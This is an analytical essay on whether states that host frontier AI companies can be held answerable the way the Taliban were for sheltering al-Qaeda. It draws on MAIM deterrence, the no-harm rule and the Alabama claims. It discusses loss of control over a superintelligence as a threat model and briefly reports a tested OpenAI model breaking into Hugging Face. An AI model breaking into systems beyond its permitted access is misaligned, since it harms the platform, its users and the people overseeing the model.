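# Harboring Terrorists and Hosting Frontier AI Companies: Where the Analogy Fails and Where It Holds

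## The 2001 harboring doctrine and the argument for extending it to AI

The harboring doctrine is the United States' position that a state sheltering terrorists is answerable for their attacks, just as the terrorists are. President George W. Bush announced it on the evening of September 11, 2001, hours after members of al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's militant Islamist network, flew hijacked airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon and killed almost 3,000 people. Al-Qaeda ran training camps in Afghanistan, and the Taliban, the Islamist movement that controlled most of the country, let bin Laden live there. When the Taliban did not hand him over, the United States went to war with both the Taliban and al-Qaeda.

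The same reasoning can be applied to a state that hosts a different kind of dangerous private actor. A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence would far exceed human ability at nearly all such tasks, though nobody has yet shown that one exists. Some AI researchers expect that its makers could not control it, and that the result could be a catastrophe for every country, including those that had no part in building it. If they are right, a government that lets such a company work on its soil exposes foreigners to a lethal risk, as the Taliban did. Whether that government is responsible in the same way depends on exactly what the United States claimed in 2001.

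### What the United States claimed

The doctrine began with one sentence in Bush's *Address to the Nation on the Terrorist Attacks* (2001), in which he promised to make "no distinction between the terrorists who committed these acts and those who harbor them." He named no country and did not define harboring. Nine days later, in his *Address Before a Joint Session of the Congress* (2001), he applied the idea to Afghanistan. He said the Taliban were sponsoring, sheltering and supplying terrorists, and that "by aiding and abetting murder, the Taliban regime is committing murder." He then extended the doctrine to other countries, saying that from that day on the United States would regard any nation that "continues to harbor or support terrorism" as a hostile regime.

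Bush made two separate claims. He treated al-Qaeda's past killings as the Taliban's own because the Taliban had helped. His rule for other nations concerned their future conduct and applied only to a government that "continues" to shelter terrorists, so one that had sheltered them before could still escape the label by stopping.

Congress wrote part of this into domestic law. The *Authorization for Use of Military Force* (2001), which both chambers passed on September 14 and Bush signed on September 18, allowed the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against any nation, organization or person that he determined had planned, authorized, committed or aided the attacks, or had harbored those who did. Because the text lists harboring separately from aiding, it covers even a host that gave no help. It applies only to hosts of those responsible for September 11, whereas Bush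 had spoken of terrorism in general. It does not require that the host knew of the attacks in advance or that anyone had first asked the host to act.

A domestic statute gives a state no rights against other states, so the United States also relied on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defense against armed attack. In the United Nations' *Letter dated 7 October 2001 from the Permanent Representative* (2001), the American ambassador John Negroponte notified the Security Council that military action had begun. He wrote that the Taliban had made the attacks and the continuing threat possible by letting al-Qaeda use the territory they controlled as a base, and that they had refused to change this policy despite every effort. The strikes were meant to prevent and deter further attacks, and would hit Taliban military installations as well as al-Qaeda's camps. Negroponte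 wrote that the Taliban supported al-Qaeda, but he did not claim that al-Qaeda's acts were legally the Taliban's acts. His argument, the most careful version the United States produced, rests on an attack, a host that allowed the attackers a base, and the host's refusal to stop.

### The demand and the refusal

American officials had made the demand long before 2001. After al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in August 1998, President Clinton fired cruise missiles at its camps in Afghanistan. That October the State Department wrote to Mullah Omar, the Taliban's leader, that those who kept harboring terrorists "must accept responsibility for the actions of the terrorists." *The Taliban File Part IV* (Elias, 2004), a collection of declassified cables, counts 33 American contacts with the Taliban over bin Laden before the attacks, thirty under Clinton and three under Bush.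 Taliban officials gave shifting answers, saying that they had seen no proof, that bin Laden was under their full control, and that Afghans would overthrow them if they gave him up. In November 1998 the Taliban's Supreme Court found the evidence insufficient. A close aide to Omar later said that the Taliban had not passed American video evidence on to the court, because it contained nothing new. The Security Council had also ordered the Taliban to hand over bin Laden in December 2000, according to UN News' *Security Council urges Taliban to comply with texts ordering bin Laden handover*.

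Bush made the demand publicly on September 20, 2001. He told the Taliban to deliver al-Qaeda's leaders, close every training camp permanently, release the foreigners it had unjustly imprisoned, protect foreign journalists, diplomats and aid workers, and give the United States full access to the camps to verify that they had closed. He said these demands were not open to negotiation and that the Taliban would hand over the terrorists "or they will share in their fate."

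A shorter version had already gone through a private channel. According to more declassified papers, in the National Security Archive's *Secret U.S. Message to Mullah Omar* (2011), the head of Pakistan's intelligence service, Mahmud Ahmed, flew to Afghanistan on September 17 with three conditions: surrender bin Laden, surrender thirteen of his lieutenants, and close the camps. He reported that the response "was not negative on all these points." But after another visit on September 28, he told the American ambassador that Omar had agreed only to think about the proposals.

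The Taliban publicly refused on September 21. Its ambassador to Pakistan, Abdul Salam Zaeef, called the demand "an insult to Islam" and asked for a neutral investigation by the United Nations and the Organization of the Islamic Conference, the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL (2001) reported. RFE/RL treated the rejection as categorical, but other coverage of the same press conference shows that it was conditional. According to VOA's *Taleban Vows Never to Turn Over Osama bin Laden* (2001), Zaeef would not hand bin Laden over without evidence of his involvement. He also did not consider binding a recommendation by Afghan clerics that bin Laden be persuaded to leave voluntarily.

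On September 13, a week before the public ultimatum, the American ambassador told Pakistan's president that the time for dialogue with the Taliban had ended on September 11. The bombing began on October 7, and Bush announced that day, in an address published by the White House (2001), that the Taliban had met none of the demands. A week later, a reporter asked him about a new Taliban offer to turn over bin Laden. Bush replied that he did not know what the offer was and saw no need "to discuss innocence or guilt" (*Exchange With Reporters on Returning From Camp David, Maryland*, 2001).

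The Taliban refused to surrender bin Laden on the terms it received, and the United States would not discuss other terms. A defender of the American position can argue that by September 2001 Washington had been talking to the Taliban for three years and had handed over evidence, which the Taliban's court set aside. A critic can answer that a host who asks for proof has not yet said no. The defender seems to have the stronger case, mainly because of the record before 2001. Nobody disputes that the demand was specific and public, went to the government in control of the territory, and came with a stated consequence.

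### From Afghanistan to AI

The closest thing to such a doctrine in writing about AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed it in 2025. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* restates the reasoning in reply to critics. It argues that a superpower that saw a rival about to turn a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage would threaten to sabotage any project it considered an imminent threat to its survival. Knowing this, the rival would have a reason to hold back.

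The threatened measures escalate from espionage on a rival's progress, to covert cyberattacks on its project, to physical strikes on the data centers that house the computers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think such sabotage is relatively easy, so they hold that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, whether or not any government adopts it as policy.

MAIM and the harboring doctrine can both lead one state to attack targets inside another to stop what goes on there, but for different reasons. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that MAIM, unlike mutual assured destruction, does not center on retaliation, because the sabotage comes before the harm. A government acting on MAIM would strike because it feared the outcome, whether or not the rival had broken any duty. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,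 a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, lists seven conditions for deterrence to work. They include a red line that the deterring side can monitor and communicate clearly, a credible capability and will to act, and an opponent sufficiently responsive to costs and benefits, but none requires the opponent to be at fault.

MAIM is also a theory about states. MIRI treats the governments of the United States and China as the deterring and deterred parties, but most developers of the most capable AI are private companies. Governments could change that by nationalizing them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* asks what would lead a government to decide that a leading AI developer is too important to leave in private hands, a question that reached the general public in early 2026, when the US Department of War clashed with Anthropic over military use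 of AI. But as long as the companies stay private, a threat against Washington or Beijing works only if that government is able and willing to restrain a company. MIRI's condition about responsiveness therefore also requires that the government's change of mind reach the people who run the training. The harboring doctrine is useful here mainly because it addresses what a government owes outsiders on account of private actors at home, which MAIM does little to explain.

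No author appears to have drawn the comparison explicitly. The argument below is a reconstruction based on the American statements of 2001 and the fears behind MAIM, and it should not be attributed to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang or to any government.

### The argument in five premises

1. A private actor does grave harm abroad, or threatens to.
2. The host state, on whose territory the actor is based and works, knows this.
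3. The host state can stop it.
4. The host state has a duty to stop it.
5. Other states asked the host to stop it, and the host refused.

Therefore the host state is answerable.

American officials in 2001 had some support for each premise, but more for some than for others. The harm was beyond dispute. On knowledge, they could cite the evidence that the State Department had sent in August 1998, although the Taliban never accepted that it proved anything. It is less clear whether the Taliban could have seized bin Laden. Zaeef said on September 21 that he had no information on bin Laden's whereabouts. On September 30, in remarks that RFE/RL (2001) reported the next day, he said that bin Laden was under the Taliban's "control" and that only the security people responsible for his safety knew where he was. That comes close to conceding that the Taliban could have seized him, but it does not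 show that they could have survived doing so. The cables contradict one another on this point. Taliban officials told American diplomats that handing bin Laden over would bring the regime down, but also that very few Afghans wanted him in the country.

Bush took the duty for granted, and so did most of his audience. Extending it to AI requires an argument, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases one on human rights law. The paper starts from the limitation that human rights law binds states but is awkward to apply directly to companies. But states also have a positive obligation to protect the right to life by taking adequate measures, including continuous supervision, to prevent arbitrary deprivation of life. On this view, the obligation holds whether a public body or a private enterprise controls the design of an AI system, so a government cannot escape it on the grounds that the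 laboratory is privately owned.

This only partly supports the fourth premise. A state owes human rights duties primarily to people under its own jurisdiction, but the harboring argument depends on a duty to people abroad. With a superintelligence, fulfilling one duty might in practice fulfill the other, because a government that protected its own population from a worldwide catastrophe would also protect everyone else. Foreigners would then benefit from the duty, but it does not follow that their governments could demand that the state fulfill it, and the fifth premise concerns that demand.

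The fifth premise currently has the least support in the case of AI. Bush publicly threatened the Taliban with consequences if they refused his demands, but no government appears to have made a similar public threat to get another to shut down or restrain a named AI company. Researchers have drafted a treaty that would ban superintelligence. If such a treaty took effect, it could create both a duty for host states and an occasion to demand that they meet it. Until someone makes such a demand, the argument concerns only what would follow if a host state received one and refused.

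### What "answerable" could mean

The conclusion can mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement about harboring comes from sliding between them.

On the mildest reading, the host has breached its duty of due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable steps to prevent private actors on its territory from causing harm abroad. A host that breaches this duty is responsible for its own omission, not for what the private actor did. If it made a serious effort to prevent the harm and failed, it has still met the standard. This reading depends very little on the fifth premise, because a government that knows of the danger and can act has this duty before anyone asks it to act. The request matters mostly as evidence, since the host cannot claim ignorance after receiving it.

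Attribution goes further by treating the private actor's conduct as the state's own, so that the host is responsible for the killing itself. Bush made this claim in the sentence about murder. The five premises do not establish attribution on their own, because lawyers ordinarily ask whether the state directed, controlled or later adopted the conduct, and a government that knowingly tolerates it may have done none of these. Bush in effect added a premise when he said that the Taliban sponsored and supplied terrorists as well as sheltering them. Attributing an AI company's conduct to its host state requires a similar premise, for example that the state directs the work in question.

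The license to use force is the claim that other states may attack targets on the host's territory without its consent. It has the most serious consequences of the three conclusions, but it need not rest on attribution. In his letter, Negroponte relied instead on an armed attack that had already happened and a threat he described as ongoing. If no attack has happened yet, states that claim self-defense usually have to argue that one is imminent, meaning about to happen. Preventive force, used against a danger that may arise later, has far less legal support. Force must also be necessary, which is harder to show while the host is still willing to talk. The fifth premise therefore matters for this conclusion, as does the dispute over how firmly the Taliban refused.

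### How to test a difference

Al-Qaeda and an AI company differ in many ways, but a difference counts as a disanalogy only if it weakens one of the five premises or one of the additions that attribution and force require. For example, al-Qaeda trained its recruits in remote camps while AI companies rent offices in large cities, but no premise depends on location.

A relevant difference between the two cases may defeat only part of the argument. Suppose an AI company has harmed nobody so far, and the whole case against it rests on a forecast. A foreign government that wants to bomb its data centers cannot point to an armed attack, so it has to show that one is imminent. There is also no harmful conduct to attribute to the host state. But if the forecast is good enough, the host state still has a duty to prevent the harm, because prevention always concerns harm that has not happened yet, so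 the analogy still supports regulation even though it fails to justify bombing.

The terrorist case needs to be described as carefully as the AI case. The Taliban repeatedly asked for evidence, and Washington judged that it had supplied enough, so it is inaccurate to say that the Taliban simply defied the world. A government hosting an AI company would also ask for evidence that the danger is real. The two cases therefore do not differ in whether the host asks for evidence, though they might differ in the quality of the evidence.

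The doctrine could also be wrong even if the analogy is sound. If the United States was wrong to claim a license to use force against the Taliban, then even a perfect likeness between the Taliban and a state that hosts an AI company would give nobody a license to use force against that state. Someone who rejects the American claim of 2001 can still accept that host states have a duty to prevent harm, and can insist that Washington and Beijing meet it.

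## Lawful companies and sheltered criminals

Al-Qaeda existed largely to commit murder, which every country punishes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are registered companies that pay taxes and sell their products openly. A defender of the host state can argue that this difference defeats the fourth premise, the duty to stop the private actor, because a government must stop crimes on its territory but owes nobody a duty to stop a business that breaks no law. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because it depends on which law the business has to obey.

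### Whose law counts

The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that drafts and codifies international law, completed its articles on state responsibility in 2001. Under Article 3, international law alone determines whether a state has committed an international wrong, even if the state's own law permits the conduct. The Commission adds that an act can be wrongful even if domestic law required it. One of its examples is the *Wimbledon*, a ship that Germany turned away from the Kiel Canal. Germany argued that its neutrality orders forbade the passage. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, ruled that Germany had promised free passage in the Treaty of Versailles and that its orders could not override that promise.

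Few people would object to applying this rule to the Taliban. The Taliban made the law in most of Afghanistan, and their Supreme Court had found the evidence against bin Laden insufficient in 1998. If domestic permission were an excuse, any government could escape its duties to other countries by legalizing whatever its guests wanted to do. The rule applies equally to the United States and China. A company's compliance with American law shows that the United States has not forbidden its work, but the United States may still have had a duty to other countries to restrict that work.

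Article 3 also protects host states, because conduct that violates a state's own law is an international wrong only if it breaches an international obligation. The stronger objection is therefore that no rule of international law forbids training a powerful AI system. That is correct, so a critic of the host state has to name some other obligation. The two candidates differ in what they assume about the private actor.

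### Tolerated wrongs and hazardous industries

A state may be responsible for tolerating private acts that wrong another state. In 1923, assassins on Greek soil killed the chairman and several members of an international commission marking the Greek-Albanian border. Jurists consulted by the League of Nations concluded that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and to catch the criminals. The International Law Commission gives the example of private individuals seizing an embassy. The host government is not responsible for the seizure itself, but it is responsible if it failed to take the necessary steps to protect the embassy or regain control of it. The Commission notes that states have been called to account for omissions at least as often as for actions.

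The complaint against the Taliban was of this kind. Such a complaint fits AI companies less well, because training a model does not by itself wrong any foreign state.

The other obligation, which international lawyers call the no-harm rule, applies even without a wrongdoer. A chemical plant or a dam can be lawful, useful and well run and still endanger people across a border, and the government that hosts it then has to keep the danger under control. Most of the legal case against a state that hosts AI companies has to rest on this rule.

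### The no-harm rule

The classic case concerns a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose sulfur dioxide drifted south and damaged crops and timber in Washington State. A private company owned the smelter, and smelting was legal in Canada. The United States and Canada took the dispute to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal held that Canada had a duty to see that the smelter's conduct conformed to Canada's international obligations. The smelter had to stop causing damage in Washington through its fumes, but it could keep operating under emission controls that the tribunal imposed, and Canada paid compensation. The tribunal limited the duty to cases with "serious consequences."

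The International Law Commission (2001) turned the principle into a general scheme in a second set of articles, on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. The articles cover activities that international law does not prohibit but that risk causing significant harm abroad through their physical consequences. The host, which the Commission calls the state of origin, must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent the harm or at least minimize the risk. The Commission limited the articles to activities "not prohibited" partly so that a threatened state could demand prevention without having to prove the activity unlawful. The lawfulness of AI companies, which was offered as a decisive objection, therefore brings them within the articles' scope.

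Under this scheme, the host must identify the activities on its territory that carry such a risk and require its prior authorization for them. Activities already under way need authorization too. The host must base each authorization on an assessment of the possible harm abroad. If an operator violates the conditions, the host must take appropriate action, which can include withdrawing authorization. Threatened states have a right to be consulted but cannot veto the activity. A host that neglects these requirements breaches its own duty, but its failure does not make the activity itself illegal.

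The standard throughout is due diligence, and the effort it requires of the host depends on the hazard. The International Law Commission describes an "ultra-hazardous" activity as one whose danger rarely materializes but would be grave if it did, and calls for much stricter policies and more vigorous enforcement for such activities. A state with a developed economy and strong institutions is also expected to do more than a poor one, so the United States owes more care over a dangerous industry than the Taliban would have owed over the same industry.

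These articles are not a treaty. The United Nations General Assembly took note of them, and as of July 2015 the International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* listed no treaty concluded on their basis. The underlying duty has firmer support. ESIL's *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law* recounts that the International Court of Justice, in a dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, referred to a state's "obligation to exercise due diligence in preventing significant transboundary harm." Even if a host state could plausibly deny that the Commission's detailed rules on authorization bind it, it could not easily deny that it has some duty to prevent serious harm to its neighbors.

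### Whether harm from AI is physical

The requirement of physical consequences is a more serious obstacle. The International Law Commission adopted it to keep the subject manageable, and meant it to exclude harm from monetary or socio-economic policy. The harm has to arise from the nature of the activity "in response to a natural law," without an intervening policy decision. For example, the Commission says the articles cover the risk that a weapons stockpile explodes by accident, but not the risk that an army fires the weapons at someone.

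Some harms that people fear from AI, such as lost jobs or political disinformation, clearly fall outside this limit. If a terrorist used a model's advice to make a pathogen, the deaths would be a physical harm, but they would follow from the terrorist's decision, much as shelling follows from an army's decision.

Loss of control over a superintelligence is harder to classify. No government or person would have decided on the harm. The system would cause it because of how its makers had trained it, and in that respect the catastrophe would resemble the exploding depot. A skeptic can reply that a machine's choice among possible actions is nothing like sulfur dioxide blowing downwind. Novelty alone does not put AI outside the articles, because the Commission refused to list the activities it had in mind on the ground that technology would soon make any list out of date. The depot seems the better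 comparison for a system that has escaped its makers' control, but no court has ruled on the point.

American tort law has a similar limit. In July 2026, after a model that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the legal scholar Keith Porcaro proposed classing advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, like blasting with dynamite or handling nuclear waste. Under this doctrine, a defendant pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) suggests that the provider hosting a model and the user running it might share the liability, and that juries would not have to decide what counts as reasonable care in AI research. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of injury or property damage, whereas the recent break-ins involved data. He thinks courts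 could extend the doctrine, especially where a computer intrusion leads to physical harm, and that state legislatures could also act.

Calling an activity "ultrahazardous" makes a company liable under American tort law for the harm it causes, however careful it was, while under the Commission's articles it raises the level of care that the government must show. If American courts adopted Porcaro's proposal, that alone would not put the United States in breach of any duty to other countries, but the government would find it awkward to tell them that AI needed only ordinary supervision.

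A duty of care toward other states may also exist outside the Commission's articles, where the physical limit does not apply. According to Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow the development and deployment of AI agents (systems that act by themselves) on their territory. This duty would cover harm to foreign states, companies and individuals, whether an agent malfunctioned or somebody misused it. But Just Security also warns that state responsibility usually concerns foreseeable harm and that an agent's behavior may be unpredictable. A much older dispute offers better evidence that a host can owe such a duty even when the harm depends on other people's decisions.

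### The Alabama claims

Soon after the American Civil War began in 1861, the secessionist Confederacy sent agents to Britain to buy ships that could attack the North's merchant fleet. Britain had declared itself neutral on May 13, but its Foreign Enlistment Act of 1819 placed only narrow restrictions on helping foreign navies. *Swords into Plowshares* (Park, 2021) recounts that when officials tried to stop one vessel, the *Alexandra*, in 1863, a court found that the act prohibited fitting out and arming a warship but not building one. A British shipyard could therefore lawfully build a hull for the Confederacy if someone else armed it.

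The Laird yard at Birkenhead, near Liverpool, built the most notorious of these ships as Hull 290. To hide its purpose, the builders named it the *Enrica* and let people think it was for the Italian government. Charles Francis Adams, the American envoy in London, urged Britain to detain the ship. Lord John Russell, the foreign secretary, relied on false information from the shipbuilders and replied that he could not act without evidence. The American consul in Liverpool then collected letters by Confederate agents and sworn statements from sailors they had recruited, and Adams forwarded them to Russell. While the government deliberated, the ship left port on a supposed trial run, with music and guests on board, and the order to stop it came too late.

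The ship took on its guns at Terceira, in the Portuguese Azores, and entered Confederate service in August 1862 as the *Alabama*, with a mostly British crew. According to Park, it captured sixty Northern merchant ships and whalers over the next two years. A Northern warship sank it off Cherbourg in June 1864.

After the war the United States demanded compensation, and some American politicians saw the quarrel as a chance to annex Canada. In the Treaty of Washington of May 1871, the two governments instead agreed to submit the claims to five arbitrators in Geneva. The treaty laid down three rules, which the Tribunal of Arbitration's *The Geneva Award in the "Alabama" Claims* reproduces. First, a neutral government had to use due diligence to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from equipping a ship that the government had reasonable ground to believe would make war on a country with which it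 was at peace, and to stop such a ship from leaving. Second, it could not let either side use its ports as a naval base or a source of military supplies and recruits. Third, it had to use due diligence to prevent violations of these duties in its ports and by anyone in its jurisdiction.

The parties disagreed about what diligence meant. Britain proposed "such care as Governments ordinarily employ in their domestic concerns." The United States wanted care proportioned to the importance of the matter and to the strength of the government exercising it. In 2001, the International Law Commission thought the arbitrators had leaned toward the American definition. The arbitrators held that a neutral must exercise diligence "in exact proportion to the risks" to which its failure would expose the warring parties. They also rejected Britain's argument that its officials had lacked the legal power to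 do more. Their finding, printed in Britain's official journal, the London Gazette, was that Britain could not excuse itself by "the insufficiency of the legal means of action which it possessed," which meant that it should have changed any law too weak to stop the ship.

All five arbitrators, including the British member, Sir Alexander Cockburn, found Britain at fault over the *Alabama*, though Cockburn gave his own reasons and refused to sign the award. Four found it at fault over the *Florida*, another cruiser from Liverpool. A colonial judge in Nassau had cleared that ship even though a Royal Navy officer had reported guns, ammunition and a large Confederate flag on board. The tribunal held that the acquittal did not relieve Britain of responsibility under international law. The same reasoning would apply to a Taliban official who relied on the ruling of the Taliban's Supreme Court.

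The arbitrators did not hold Britain liable for every Confederate ship connected with its ports. They unanimously cleared it over five other cruisers. They also cleared it over the *Shenandoah* for the period before that ship reached Melbourne, where the captain secretly enlisted men after giving his word as a gentleman that he had not. On September 14, 1872, by four votes to one, they awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold, which Park values at nearly $330 million in today's money. They refused compensation for the cost of chasing the raiders and for the profits American shipowners might have made.

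The case is an answer to the objection from legality. A private industry in Britain did work that British law at least partly allowed. The United States warned Britain and supplied evidence, but Britain acted too late. The United States did not attack Britain, but Britain had to pay damages. It had to pay even though the harm reached the victims through the deliberate decisions of Confederate officers and would therefore fit poorly within the Commission's articles on physical consequences.

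The precedent calls for caution for two reasons. First, Britain had consented to the rules, and the history chapter *The Treaty of Washington* reports that it stated in the treaty that they did not describe international law as it had stood during the war. Second, Britain accepted arbitration partly because Canada's long border was unfortified and an American invasion was a real possibility, so the parties did not settle the matter purely out of respect for law.

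The timing also limits the comparison with Afghanistan. By 1872 the war was over and the *Alabama* had sunk eight years earlier, so the United States could safely limit the dispute to money. Al-Qaeda was still operating in October 2001. The *Alabama* case shows that a breach of the duty to prevent can lead to compensation and does not automatically license the use of force. But the absence of an attack on Britain does not prove that force is always unlawful against a state harboring a group that is still dangerous.

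But compensation would be of little use in an AI catastrophe. Lost ships and cargo can be priced, but a disaster that overwhelmed every government would leave no tribunal to make an award and perhaps nobody to receive it. Tran (2026) observes in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that the worst cross-border harms from AI would exceed what any single state could remedy. For such harms, the most important part of the Alabama case is Britain's neglected duty to act while the ship was still in the yard.

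### Frontier developers as regulated businesses

Governments have begun to supervise the companies. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models, reduce their systemic risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand information, test models itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

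In the United States, the states were the first to regulate frontier AI developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, and Illinois has also passed a law on frontier developers.

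These laws count differently toward a host's duty. The no-harm rule binds the state where the activity takes place, and most of the leading American companies train their models in the United States. EU regulation may well make those models safer, but the EU is regulating what the companies sell in Europe, so the United States cannot count that regulation toward its own duty. It can count California's laws, because the International Law Commission treats the organs of a territorial unit as organs of the state for the purposes of state responsibility. For the same reason, the federal government cannot excuse a gap by saying that the matter belonged to California.

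### Whether regulation is enough

A host state now has a better defense than legality. The International Law Commission accepts that when private companies carry on a hazardous activity, the government's obligation is limited to establishing an appropriate regulatory framework and applying it. A state that requires safety plans and incident reports, and punishes companies that ignore these requirements, can say that it is meeting this duty. The Taliban could not point to anything comparable for al-Qaeda's camps. If this defense succeeds, the fourth premise still holds, but the host has met its duty and other states have no breach to complain of.

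The defense fails if the regulation is too weak for the risk. In 1986, pollution from a Swiss plant owned by the chemical company Sandoz poisoned the Rhine and led to a dispute with Germany. Sandoz was a respectable company in a country with the rule of law, but the Swiss government acknowledged responsibility for a lack of due diligence because it had not regulated the industry adequately. Britain had a statute on foreign enlistment, but it lost the Geneva arbitration because the statute and its enforcement were too weak for the danger.

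The Commission's articles require prior authorization for any activity within their scope, but neither California nor New York requires developers to get permission before training a frontier model. *From Compute to Coercion* proposes a stricter approach, in which states carry out their duty of diligence by regulating the cloud companies that rent out computing power. States could require these companies to identify their customers, keep records, report defined kinds of high-risk activity and suspend access in certain cases. A host that used none of these options would have trouble showing that it had taken all appropriate measures.

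Other states might be able to make this complaint before a disaster happens. The International Law Commission recognizes no general rule that an international wrong requires damage, so whether a failure to act is a breach before any damage occurs depends on the particular obligation. If the duty to license dangerous activities is binding, a state could breach it on the day an unlicensed activity starts.

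How much regulation is enough depends on how large the risk is, and governments disagree widely about that. The United States could probably meet the standard of diligence that Britain proposed in 1872 by pointing to the care it takes with other industries at home. The standard that the United States itself proposed requires care that matches the size of the danger and the power of the government responsible. Laws that mostly require disclosure would be unlikely to meet that standard if the companies' work could kill people in every country.

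## Economic value and government backing

A host state has a lot to lose from laws strict enough to match the danger, because the leading AI companies bring in investment and tax revenue, and some supply its armed forces. This differs from the Taliban's case in two ways. First, the companies are worth far more to their hosts than bin Laden was to the Taliban, which affects whether a threat can make a host give them up. Second, governments back some of the companies with money and contracts, which affects whether a company's conduct counts as the state's own.

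### What a host would give up

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest stock-market debut on record. The share price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, or $1.1 trillion without stock options and similar claims, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), which draws on company filings. Its market value was about $1.27 trillion at the end of the first trading day, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Revenue in the first half of 2026 rose 1,300 percent to $16.3 billion, according to WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), and third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion. Anthropic still made an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter, and it has committed to spend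 nearly $900 billion on computing.

Figures for OpenAI are less reliable because the company is still private and reporters got them from unnamed sources. By November 6, it had raised about $11 billion in new investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), citing Bloomberg. Its third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, citing CNBC.

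Both valuations rest mostly on the profits investors expect, and investors may be wrong. The Nasdaq, the American exchange where many technology companies trade, fell by more than 11 percent between early October and Anthropic's debut, partly over fears of an AI bubble. If there is a bubble, a host that restrained the companies would lose less than these figures suggest. But a government that ordered a halt would get the blame for the fall in share prices, even if the shares had been overpriced.

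Al-Qaeda gave the Taliban money and fighters for their war against rival Afghan factions. This support mattered to a poor and isolated movement, but it was worth a tiny fraction of a leading AI company. The Taliban's heaviest losses from giving up bin Laden would have been political. They claimed that handing him over would bring them down, and yielding to a public ultimatum would have damaged their religious authority.

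### How large a threat has to be

A simple inequality shows why the difference in value matters. Let V be the value that a host surrenders by complying with a demand, C the cost of the punishment if it refuses, and p the probability that the punishment actually comes. A host that cares only about these quantities gives way when

p × C > V

For an illustration, take the market value of Anthropic and the reported valuation of OpenAI, which together come to about $2.52 trillion. Suppose that a demand to stop training more capable models would wipe out half of that sum, while the companies went on selling the models they already have. V is then $1.26 trillion, and the punishment has to be correspondingly large:

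| Probability of punishment | Cost that the punishment must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100% | $1.26 trillion |
| 50% | $2.52 trillion |
| 10% | $12.6 trillion |
| 1% | $126 trillion |

If the chance of punishment is 10 percent, the punishment has to cost the host roughly two fifths of what the American economy produces in a year. A host with only $1 billion at stake would give way to the same 10 percent chance of losing just over $10 billion, so the threat against the host of the AI companies has to be 1,260 times as large. The threat also has to keep growing, because the value at stake can rise quickly. OpenAI's reported valuation rose by 47 percent between March and November 2026. If the total value at stake rose at the same rate, a threat that was barely sufficient in March would have been only about two thirds as large as needed by November. The chance of punishment is also probably very low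 when the host is a nuclear power that can retaliate.

A threat can also work if the attack would destroy what the host wants to keep. If it would destroy a share d of the value, the host gives way when p × (C + dV) > V. When the attack is certain and would destroy nine tenths of the value, C only has to exceed $126 billion, which is the attraction of sabotage, the method Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on. But if the host thinks the chance of an attack is only 50 percent, C must still exceed about $1.39 trillion.

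Great economic value gives a host a reason to defy a threat, but the Afghan case shows that a host can defy one without it, so the inequality should not be relied on too heavily. The Taliban had little money at stake and faced a war that would drive them from power, yet they did not surrender bin Laden. They may have underestimated p, since the United States had issued many warnings after its 1998 missile strikes without using force again. They may also have believed that surrendering him would bring them down anyway, in which case complying would have been as bad for them as the war.

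### American refusals to slow down

Market value is only a rough measure of V. It leaves out tax revenue, benefits to users and any military advantage, all of which raise V. Any harm the host expects the technology to do to its own people should lower V. A government convinced that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone would find V negative and would stop the companies without being threatened. The Taliban had no such reason to stop al-Qaeda, whose main targets were abroad.

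In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called on the United States to coordinate with China on slowing AI development. President Donald Trump answered that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT," according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Later that month he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and likened fears about AI to "hoaxes" about global warming and Russia, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

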